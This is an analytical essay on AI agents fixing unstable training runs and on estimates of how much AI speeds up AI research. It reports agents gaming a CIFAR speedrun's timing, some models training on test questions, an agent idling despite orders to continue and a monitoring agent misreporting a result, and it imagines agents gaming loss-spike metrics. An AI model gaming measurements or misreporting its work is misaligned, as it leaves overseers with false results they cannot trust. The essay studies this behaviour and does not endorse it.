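Agents can also exploit the way a test measures success. The goal of the CIFAR speedrun is to train an image classifier to 94% accuracy as fast as possible on one chip. Starting from the record of 1.98 seconds, Fable 5 appeared to cut the training time by 22%. After graders removed changes that only affected the measurement, the reduction was 7.6%, to 1.83 seconds.

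The real gain came from training on shrunken images first and full-size ones later, a technique common in other image competitions but not previously used in this one. The other changes gamed the measurement. They included preparing data before timing began, resubmitting the same code in the hope of getting a faster machine, and pausing for a minute so the chip could cool down. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 also gamed the measurement, but still could not beat the record.

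The same behaviour would be dangerous in an agent that manages a large training run. An agent trying to eliminate loss spikes could hide the tokens with the highest loss, which made the model learn worse in Chen and colleagues' experiments. It could also prevent most spikes by setting a very low learning rate, but the model would be worse. The agent's score would therefore have to include the quality of the finished model, which takes much longer to measure than loss spikes.

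### Choosing the next experiment

Most of the skill in fixing a training fault is in deciding what to test. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures this separately from programming ability. The model under test proposes experiments and interprets the results, while a second AI, the same in every attempt, writes and runs the code. The eight tasks include choosing pretraining data, pretraining small models and fine-tuning existing ones. Each attempt gets 40 hours of computing on a single chip.

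Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two per task, to do the same tasks with the same coding assistant, and used the best human attempt as the baseline. A model that reaches the expert's final score in 20 hours, when the expert needed 40, has a compute multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt by the model cost about $282, compared with $9,123 for one by an expert.

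This multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. But the models' final scores have doubled only about every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no clear acceleration. The two trends can differ because progress on a task slows as the easy improvements run out. If an expert spends the last 20 hours gaining a few points, a model that gains those points early saves half the computing but finishes only slightly ahead.

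Three results are especially relevant to training faults.

First, the models were worse than the experts at judging whether a result was real. The best experts began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs, and they ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed.

Clear scoring also helped. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method in four tasks, Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The drop was not statistically significant with so few tasks, and the experts had not attempted the harder version. Still, an engineer who suspects a silent fault has no score to check, so the lower figure is probably closer to that situation.

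None of the 540 submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component that was new to the literature, and the same was true of the human experts' submissions. Some stability fixes combine or adapt known ideas, as DeepSeek did when it applied a procedure from the 1960s to its mixing matrices, but anticipatory routing may have needed more invention.

*TasteVal* gives the model a problem, so it doesn't test how well models choose which problem to work on. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested a related skill by asking models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% agreement among the researchers themselves. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had agents write proposals based on the literature up to 2025, then compared them with what researchers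 published in 2026. The agents matched the broad directions but did much worse on concrete approaches. Both tests reward agreement with people, so a good idea that people had overlooked would score badly.

### Giving up on a failing plan

An agent may fix every fault within a plan without noticing that the plan itself is wrong. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (Lim, Huang and colleagues, 2026) looked for this problem in 1,338 records of agents that had ten hours to improve a small pretrained model. It distinguished changes of strategy, such as a different training algorithm, data source or sequence of stages, from smaller adjustments, such as a new learning rate.

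The agents were reliable at the smaller adjustments. They fixed failed runs and improved the models on all seven benchmarks. But only 74 of 3,557 pairs of consecutive training runs (2.1%) differed in strategy. The initial strategy depended more on the agent than on the task. Claude Code usually started by retraining all of a model's parameters and Codex by training a small set of them, whatever the benchmark.

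Lim and colleagues then tested whether the agents lacked knowledge. They gave Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, a journal of past experiments, a library of training advice and a second AI that assessed its models. With this help, the agent closed 75% of the gap to the developer's finished model, compared with 49% without it. Yet it followed all 22 of the assessor's suggestions for smaller adjustments and none of the 21 for a new strategy. In one case it wrote the program for a reinforcement learning stage but never ran it.

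A single human instruction to switch strategy partway through a run raised the agent's final score on all three benchmarks tested, by up to 17.44 points. When told to reconsider its strategy but not given an alternative, the agent kept the old one every time. Lim and colleagues chose when to switch and which strategy to switch to, and they tried this on only one run per benchmark, so the result shows that a better option existed but not how often switching helps.

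The same weakness would waste a lot of compute in an unstable run, because an agent that only made small adjustments might keep restarting the run without fixing the problem. *K2-Horizon*'s rule-based monitor kept restarting from a bad checkpoint until engineers rolled the run back further, and DeepSeek's rollbacks failed until the company changed how V4 chose its experts.

Newer models may be better at this. In Prime Intellect's May test, agents kept adding components and seldom tried removing any, but by August the strongest models tried removing components after every improvement. Lim and colleagues also tested newer models, including Fable 5, but these models either gave results that varied too much between runs or trained on the test questions, so the 2.1% figure comes only from older agents.

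### Does small-scale success carry over?

Muon, the optimiser used to train Kimi K2, was first used to set a record in the NanoGPT speedrun. People invented it, but a discovery made by AI could follow the same path. Muon's efficiency carried over from 124 million parameters to a trillion, but so did its tendency to make attention scores grow. Speedrunners had no reason to fix this, and Moonshot had to develop QK-clip to keep the scores from growing out of control.

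An agent that picks ideas by their results in tiny models would also miss some of the best ones, because the gains from new algorithms tend to grow with scale. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* reports this pattern for 2012 to 2023.

Rare failures are the hardest to test for. The 32-billion-parameter K2 model needed about 1.2 rollbacks per 100,000 steps. If such failures occur at random, a 10,000-step test has an 89% chance of finishing without one even if their cause hasn't been fixed. Engineers would need a test of about 250,000 steps, almost a quarter of the full run, to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure in an unrepaired run. METR similarly notes that the effect of a pretraining change on a frontier model may not be clear until developers have spent millions of dollars on computing.

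Testing a fix takes much less compute if the failure can be reproduced. When a run fails repeatedly soon after the same checkpoint, an agent can restart from there with different fixes and see within a few dozen steps whether each one works. It can also reproduce a known mechanism in a small model, as researchers did with attention scores. AI is therefore likely to help first with failures that recur quickly or have a known cause. For failures that come late and rarely, compute may limit progress more than ideas do, which is a small-scale version of the compute-bottleneck dispute.

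A model that could predict the outcomes of experiments would make some of them unnecessary. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from a description and the results of earlier ones. The best model's error was about halfway between the error from assuming the last score would repeat and the lowest error that random variation allows. On the current trend, models would close 90% of that gap by October 2030. But these experiments ran on one chip, and predicting an average score is easier than predicting a rare failure in a run thousands of times larger.

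### Kernels and AlphaEvolve

Kernels are the low-level programs that carry out a model's arithmetic on a chip. They are a good target for AI because software can check that a new version gives the right answer and measure how fast it runs. In May 2025, Google DeepMind announced that its coding agent AlphaEvolve had made one of the kernels used to train Gemini 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. AlphaEvolve itself uses a Gemini model, so Gemini had helped to speed up its own training, which is recursive self-improvement on a small scale. At the sixfold yearly rate of progress that Ho, Denain and colleagues estimated, a 1% saving equals about two days of progress.

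A year later, the person who spoke to Dwarkesh Patel for *Notes on pretraining parallelisms and failed training runs* still doubted that AI would fully automate kernel writing soon. He argued that Nvidia has the best kernel engineers in the world, and that even they had taken a long time to get the most out of its Blackwell chips. A reader replied that those engineers had probably done most of the work by hand, before capable AI was available, so their difficulty is weak evidence of what AI can do now.

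Agents were already contributing to kernels by then. Two of the four AI-credited NanoGPT records came from kernel work, one by merging several operations and the other by improving memory access. In the later CIFAR test, Fable 5 also rewrote parts of the low-level code. These results show that agents can improve kernels for familiar chips when speed is easy to measure. They are consistent with the view of Patel's contact, who doubted that agents could automate all of the work, including for new hardware.

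Faster kernels can also introduce biased rounding errors, which a single check of the output within a small tolerance could miss.

### Agents that watch training runs

AI labs have published more about AI launching and monitoring training runs than about AI repairing them. At Cursor, which makes AI coding tools and trains models on SpaceX's Colossus supercomputer, researchers can start a run by messaging an agent. *Scaling Model Training Through Recursive Self-Improvement and Agent-Driven Research Automation* (2026), ZenML's summary of a talk by Cursor's Lee Robinson, describes agents that watch the runs and page a researcher if something breaks, so that a failure at night doesn't waste hours of computing. ZenML notes that the talk gave little detail on how Cursor handles failures, but people probably still decide what to do about many of them, since the agents page a researcher.

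METR reports that 4 of 18 Anthropic staff surveyed for the Mythos Preview system card thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher after three more months of work on the tools around it. The sample is small, and the question was broader than fixing training problems. Deciding how to rescue a large training run usually takes someone more senior than an entry-level researcher.

Prime Intellect's May experiment shows how agents can fail at supervision. Claude Code repeatedly decided that it had run out of ideas and waited for instructions, despite orders to continue, and was idle for about 22 hours in its first session. Codex kept working but sometimes spent hours on the same few settings. People stepped in about 100 times, mostly to check on progress. A monitoring agent meant to take over these checks reported Codex's best result as 3,027 steps instead of about 2,950 because it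 overlooked a run that Codex had not formally saved.

These were general-purpose agents from the spring of 2026, and by August Prime Intellect could leave newer models to work for days. But an error in a status report matters much more when the run costs millions of dollars.

### When a finished run produces a worse model

A training run can finish normally and still give a laboratory a worse model to build on. Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues showed this in *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training* (EACL 2026) with OLMo-2, an open model with published training data. They had the model write a billion tokens of text, continued its pretraining on that text, and repeated the process twice, each time with the resulting model. In the version shown here, the model wrote each text without any starting text. The table gives the average score on six benchmarks and the perplexity on the original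 training data (lower perplexity is better).

| Round | 7B score | 7B perplexity | 13B score | 13B perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 59.9 | 11.04 | 65.3 | 9.61 |
| 1 | 59.5 | 11.34 | 64.5 | 9.32 |
| 2 | 58.9 | 11.65 | 64.2 | 9.96 |
| 3 | 58.6 | 11.84 | 63.6 | 10.24 |

Both models got slightly worse at the benchmarks each time, a process known as model collapse. In the first round, the larger model's perplexity improved while its benchmark score fell, so someone watching only the loss could have thought the run had succeeded. Starting each text with a few words from real documents didn't prevent the decline, and selecting texts by their perplexity didn't produce an improvement.

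To check that the training settings weren't to blame, Nakamura and colleagues trained the models with the same settings on a billion tokens of the original training data. The 7B model's score rose to 60.6 with one collection of text and 66.3 with another. The 13B model's score hardly changed, so the comparison is less convincing for that model, though it still did better than with its own text. GPT-4o chose samples of the original data over samples of the models' own text in most cases, and by a wider margin after each round.

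Other researchers have reported that models improve when they train on AI-generated text. Nakamura and colleagues think these improvements probably come from human-designed data pipelines, whose carefully written prompts, chosen tasks and quality filters bring in intelligence from outside the model. They infer this from the contrast with earlier work and did not test such a pipeline themselves. Their models are also far smaller than current frontier models.

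Automatic tests can provide the outside information without a person's involvement each time. Cursor creates complete applications with such tests, deletes some of their features and rewards the model for restoring them. The test results depend on how the code runs, not on the model's opinion of it. People designed this method, but agents could take over more of that work too. Choosing pretraining data is already one of the *TasteVal* tasks.

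## How should such an uncertain speed-up be estimated?

There are two ways to estimate how much stable training speeds up recursive self-improvement. The forward method starts with the computation that stable training saves and multiplies it by the effect of each link between that saving and faster research. This estimate will be too low if it leaves out a way that stability helps. The backward method starts with the acceleration that METR observed and divides it among the possible causes, so any error in the measured acceleration carries over into the estimate. Because the two methods go wrong in different ways, each is a useful check on the other.

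### Forward from saved computation

Suppose a laboratory stops losing computation to rollbacks and uses what it saves for experiments. The gain in research speed is then the product of three uncertain factors. The ranges below are illustrative.

| Factor | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation saved, as a share of the main run | 4% | 8.9% | 20% |
| Main-run computation divided by experimental computation | 0.1 | 0.32 | 1 |
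| Increase in research speed for each 1% more experimental computation | 0.3% | 0.42% | 0.6% |
| Product: increase in research speed | 0.12% | 1.2% | 12% |

The range for savings is the share that the K2 flagship likely lost to rollbacks. The low ratio of main-run to experimental computing roughly matches the estimate that final runs take a tenth of a laboratory's research computing. The high ratio would apply if they took half. Davidson and Houlden's parameters give 0.3% for the last factor. The true value could be higher, because most of the researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* said the main constraint on faster progress was the time that experiments take to run. One said that a backlog of experiments was already waiting for computing.

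Suppose each range has a 90% chance of containing the true value, with a 5% chance that the value is higher and a 5% chance that it is lower. The chance that all three factors exceed their high values is 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000. Even including cases where one factor is extremely high and the others are only moderately high, the chance that the product exceeds 12% is only about 0.4%. Multiplying all the high ends, and all the low ends, therefore gives a range far wider than a 90% range for the product.

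A better method is to work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. The high and low ends differ by factors of 5, 10 and 2, which are 0.70, 1.00 and 0.30 in powers of ten. Simply adding these widths gives 2.00, the hundredfold range in the table. But independent errors partly cancel, so the combined width is the square root of the sum of the squares:

√(0.70² + 1.00² + 0.30²) = 1.26

That is an 18-fold range. Centred on 1.2%, it runs from about 0.3% to 5%.

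The calculation assumes that the factors are independent and that each follows a bell curve on the log scale. The factors may be correlated, since a laboratory with unusually large main runs might also lose more of them to instability. If the first two factors had a correlation of 0.5, the range would widen to about 0.2% to 7%. Multiplying the ends of the factors' ranges would be right only if all three factors always rose and fell together.

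Most of the uncertainty comes from the ratio of main-run to experimental computation. If that ratio were known to be 0.32, the range would shrink to between 0.5% and 2.9%. Knowing the last factor exactly would hardly change the range. Laboratories already know how they divide their computing, so they could make a much better estimate without running any experiments.

The estimate of 0.3% to 5% covers only the speed-up from saved computation. Stability may also make larger models and more efficient designs possible, but each would need its own chain, and nobody has published the numbers for those chains.

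### Backward from the acceleration

METR's central estimates are that progress at Anthropic is twice as fast as before and that AI accounts for 80% of the increase, so all other causes together add 20% of the old rate. METR's range for the total speed-up is 1.3 to 3 times. If AI's share stays at 80%, other causes add between 6% and 40% of the old rate.

METR's guess of 80% depends heavily on evidence that Anthropic redacted. Published evidence supports the total better than it supports AI's share, so doubt about the redacted evidence is mainly a reason to widen the range for AI's share. This table shows how much the other causes would add, as a multiple of the old rate.

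| Total acceleration | AI explains 50% | AI explains 80% | AI explains 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.015 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

These figures are an upper limit on the part of the speed-up due to stability fixes that people made without AI, because they also include the effects of extra staff, better data and everything else that isn't AI. The limit doesn't apply to fixes that AI helped to make.

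The cap applies to the net effect of all other causes. For example, if ideas became harder to find and this lowered the rate by 0.1, the helpful causes could add 0.3 and still leave a net 0.2. The cap also excludes stability fixes made at the usual pace, because the old rate already includes them.

The forward estimate, 0.3% to 5% of the old rate of research, is below the cap in nearly every case. This only weakly supports the estimate, since many other small numbers would also be below the cap.

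### From doubled progress to a tenfold labour uplift

One can also work backward from the overall pace of progress to estimate how much AI speeds up each researcher. Cotra argues that if AI has doubled that pace, it must have sped up researchers about tenfold.

Overall capability depends on training computation as well as on compute multipliers. If computation keeps growing at its old rate, the multipliers have to provide all of the extra progress. Let A be the overall acceleration and s the share of earlier progress that came from better methods. The pace of better methods must then rise by a factor of

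x = 1 + (A − 1) / s

Doubling the total requires x = 3 if better methods provided half of the earlier progress, and x = 2.5 if they provided two-thirds. Cotra estimates a factor of about 2.5 to 3, then widens the range to 2 to 3 because the total acceleration and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

Researchers also need computing to test their ideas. Cotra assumes a Cobb-Douglas formula that weights labour and experimental computing equally, so the pace of research is the square root of labour times the square root of computing. If computing grows no faster than before, tripling the pace takes nine times the labour. A range of 2 to 3 for x therefore implies a labour uplift of 4 to 9.

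The last step allows for ideas becoming harder to find. Faster research uses up easy improvements sooner, so the uplift has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra thinks the uplift required after several months is perhaps 10, but stresses that it could be much higher or lower. An uplift of 10 means that researchers do everything ten times faster. Hiring ten times as many people would help much less because they would duplicate work and have to coordinate.

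The next table changes one assumption at a time and leaves out the last step. The basic case assumes that the acceleration is 2, that better methods provided half of earlier progress, and that labour has half the weight in research. Whitfill and Wu use a more general formula, in which σ measures how easily labour can replace computing. Cotra's version is the special case where σ is 1.

| Assumption | Pace of better methods | Labour uplift needed |
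|---|---|---|
| Basic case | 3 | 9 |
| Better methods provided two-thirds of earlier progress | 2.5 | 6.3 |
| AI sped up overall progress by 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| AI sped up overall progress by 1.7 | 2.4 | 5.8 |
| AI sped up overall progress by 3 | 5 | 25 |
| Labour has a weight of one-third | 3 | 27 |
| σ is 0.71 | 3 | 22 |
| σ is 0.83 | 3 | 12 |
| σ is 2.58 | 3 | 5.8 |

With σ at 0.5, no amount of labour could triple the pace, because the formula caps the speed-up at a factor of 2. The row for 1.7 is the most relevant, since AI probably didn't cause the whole acceleration.

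The last step adds more the longer AI has been speeding up research. Suppose that better methods normally make training 2.5 times as efficient each year, and that for six months they have arrived 2.5 times as fast. That adds nine months of normal progress, or about one extra doubling of efficiency. In Davidson and Houlden's median case, each extra doubling multiplies the labour needed to keep the same pace by about 1.8, so the required uplift rises from 6.3 to about 11, close to Cotra's figure. If the faster pace had lasted a year, the required uplift would be about 20. METR thinks that causes other than AI were important in late 2025, which suggests a shorter period and a lower figure.

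### How far can staff reports be trusted?

Cotra points out that 10 is close to the roughly 12-fold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported in informal polls. The agreement is less impressive than it looks because reasonable assumptions give anything from about 3 to 27. The staff figure has also risen very quickly. According to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the median answer was 2 in February 2026, with the model Opus 4.6, and about 4 a month later, with Mythos Preview.

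Critics already doubted the fourfold productivity figure. Todd reports that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, put the true figure at about 1.6. Redwood's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* urges Anthropic to give its own precise estimate of labour acceleration and its leaders' estimates, or to stop including the survey in its model reports if it considers the answers uninformative. It also says that it would be preferable for an outside organisation to do the surveying.

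The same correction can be applied to the 12 in at least two ways. The survey's estimate is 2.5 times Greenblatt's, and dividing 12 by 2.5 gives 4.8. But if people exaggerate more as the effect grows, it may be better to shrink the logarithm of 12 in the same proportion as the logarithm of the survey's estimate, which gives 2.3. Cotra's formulas convert these two figures into an overall acceleration of between 1.3 and 1.8, before allowing for ideas becoming harder to find. The staff reports are therefore compatible with most of METR's lower range as well as with its central estimate.

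METR criticised the survey for Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample, the wording of its questions and its coarse choice of answers. It also warned that people find it hard to answer such questions accurately at all.

Its best evidence for that warning is a trial from early 2025 in which METR randomly decided whether experienced open-source developers could use AI for each task they planned to do. METR (2026) reports that tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%, but the developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster. For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, this is like taking 119 minutes with AI and believing it took about 80, an error of a factor of about 1.5. Dividing a reported 12-fold uplift by the same factor would still leave an 8-fold uplift. The trial is strong evidence that people misjudge small effects, but it provides little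 evidence of how far they misjudge large ones.

A second trial began in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial now took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more). The 47 new developers took 4% less time (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference.

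METR considers the new data unreliable and thinks the real benefit was probably larger. Many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and a pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour may have put off others. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours by hand. The trial therefore left out many cases where AI helps most, and this problem will get worse as AI improves.

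Surveys may remain the main source of evidence for that reason, so the wording of the question matters. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers in early 2026 about the value of their work as well as their speed. The two can differ because AI makes it easy to do things of little value. A researcher might use it to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, even though the project hardly needed one. The median worker reported a threefold increase in speed but a 1.4- to 2-fold increase in value, depending on how METR phrased the question.

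Even the lower figures may be too high. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven people gave answers of 10 or more on at least two of the questions about value. METR could check the public results of two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated. The sample was also far from random, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded. METR recommends that AI companies ask managers about the value their staff produce, because managers may judge it more objectively.

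### Measuring code instead of opinions

Researchers' code output can at least be counted. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) calculated what this increase implies about labour uplift. Kwa works at METR but was giving a personal view, which some colleagues dispute.

Coding is only part of research. If researchers used to spend a share β of their time on it and AI helps with nothing else, the simplest formula is

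labour uplift = 8^β

The uplift is 2.8 if β is 0.5, 1.9 if β is 0.3, and 4.3 if β is 0.7. Kwa uses 0.5 throughout but is very unsure of that value.

The result depends surprisingly little on whether code can replace other research work. In this table, σ measures the substitution between code and other research work, not between labour and computing.

| σ | Speed-up of coding itself | Share of time now spent coding | Labour uplift |
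|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |

If extra code is of little use without other work, researchers will spend less time coding. Coding must then become enormously faster to raise output eightfold, which frees time for other work. If code can easily replace other work, researchers will spend more time coding, and a smaller speed-up is enough. The two effects cancel almost exactly when output rises about 7.4-fold.

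Counting lines of code can overstate the speed-up, because AI may use more lines to do the same thing. In METR's first trial, developers wrote about 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI (range 1.2 to 2.6). Kwa's more detailed model, in which AI helps less with important code, gives an uplift of 2.3 to 2.7, or 1.8 to 2.1 after correcting for the extra length. Researchers may also produce code of little value. If AI's code were 1.5 times as long and half of it were worthless, the eightfold increase would shrink to 2.7-fold and the uplift to 1.6, the same as Greenblatt's estimate.

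Kwa's central estimate of the uplift from coding agents alone is about 2.5. To convert this into a pace of research, Kwa cites Greenblatt's formula, which gives labour an exponent of 0.55 and computing 0.45. Under that formula, an uplift of 2.5 makes research about 1.7 times as fast, and an uplift of 3.5 doubles its pace. Cotra's figure is much higher, mainly because it also accounts for progress from training computation and for ideas becoming harder to find.

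Under Kwa's formula with β at 0.5, a tenfold uplift from coding alone would require a hundredfold increase in code. Anthropic's output per person rose from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second, still far short of 100. If AI also made all other research work three times as fast, a 33-fold increase in code would be enough. A tenfold uplift by October is therefore hard to believe unless AI also helps a great deal with planning, analysis and other non-coding work by then.

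OpenAI reports in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its researchers are contributing code faster and running more experiments, but it expects overall progress to rise more slowly than either.

### Baselines and small samples

The size of an acceleration depends on the period chosen for comparison. METR's baseline already includes the near-doubling in the pace of progress in 2024 on Epoch AI's public index. If that index and Anthropic's were comparable, progress at Anthropic would now be roughly four times as fast as it was before 2024.

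Changing the baseline also changes AI's share. Suppose the rate was 1 before 2024, 2 in 2024 and 4 by late 2026. If AI caused 80% of the second increase and none of the first, it explains 1.6 of the total increase of 3, or 53%. Everything else explains 1.4, so the cap on human-made stability fixes is much looser than with the 2024 baseline, although the facts are the same. It would therefore be a mistake to combine a share estimated for one baseline with an acceleration measured from another.

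Short periods make the rate itself uncertain. Suppose each model's score could be off by 3.5 points either way, as on the public index. The difference between two models could then be off by about 5 points. If scores rise by 30 points a year, twice an old rate of 15, the estimate from two models would vary like this:

| Time between the two models | Measured gain | Estimated acceleration |
|---|---|---|
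| 3 months | 2.5 to 12.5 points | 0.7 to 3.3 |
| 6 months | 10 to 20 points | 1.3 to 2.7 |
| 12 months | 25 to 35 points | 1.7 to 2.3 |

More models in between would narrow these ranges, but only if their errors are independent.

Todd faced this problem in the spring of 2026, when Mythos Preview seemed to represent six months of progress in two. This was a single data point, so Todd used the forward method to check whether AI assistance could have caused it. A labour uplift of 1.6 would speed up progress by a factor of only about 1.2, far less than the apparent threefold pace. Todd therefore thought it was more likely to be a fluke or the result of an unusually large increase in training computation. The model cost about five times as much to use, which suggested that it was much larger.

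That reasoning holds up fairly well for the early part of the acceleration, but anyone who kept using the spring estimate would have missed what happened afterwards.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

Greenblatt expected a speed-up factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, according to Mowshowitz, and METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration either. Greenblatt's forecast was probably too low, since METR's central estimates imply a factor of about 1.7 from AI. But the bottom of METR's range implies about 1.2, so the data don't rule it out.

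Forecasts were low partly because people underestimated how useful agents would be at large tasks. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (spring 2026) describes one such mistake. Its author had expected agents to handle easily checked software tasks about four times as long as those in METR's test suite, but the real factor seemed to be about 20. The author had also expected progress to be slightly slower in 2026 than in 2025, but now expected it to be a good deal faster.

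Many forecasters made this mistake. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, as did Todd. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they predicted would happen within six months typically took six to 18 months. The forecasts were mostly about what AI would be able to do, so they show that most groups expected too little progress, but not whether AI assistance was the reason.

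The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI milestones, revised its views in both directions within a year. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicted full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had, largely because it estimated a smaller AI speed-up of research before that point. In November 2026, the group moved its forecasts much earlier because of METR's findings. Lifland and colleagues now all think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down a great deal. They define this milestone as roughly the point where a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35% to 65%, depending on the forecaster.

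They reached the 2027 date by several methods.

| Method | Date of a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the labour uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's data on how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing benefit of each extra ECI point | July or December 2027 |
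| Full model, keeping only simulations with a speed-up of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |

These dates are close together, but the methods draw on the same few sources, mainly METR's estimate and Anthropic's own data, so one error could move several dates in the same direction. The full model also gives a later date for the milestone if its simulations must also match evidence of a speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026.

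The February date is especially fragile because so few of the original simulations matched METR's result. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November at under 4%. A 4% chance means odds of 1 to 24. If METR's findings were ten times as likely with such a speed-up as without it, the odds would become 10 to 24, a chance of 29%. To reach an even chance, the findings would have to be 24 times as likely, or the starting chance would have to be higher than 4%. The long record of underestimates is a good reason to think that 4% was too low.

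Well-informed people still disagree after seeing this evidence. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) reports a late November discussion between Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project and the researcher Ege Erdil. Kokotajlo sees a more than 50% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil puts the chance at about 20% and gives 2040 as a median date for full automation. Both said the difference was not huge. To move from about 20% to 50%, Erdil would need to see evidence that is four times as likely if such an explosion is coming as if it isn't.
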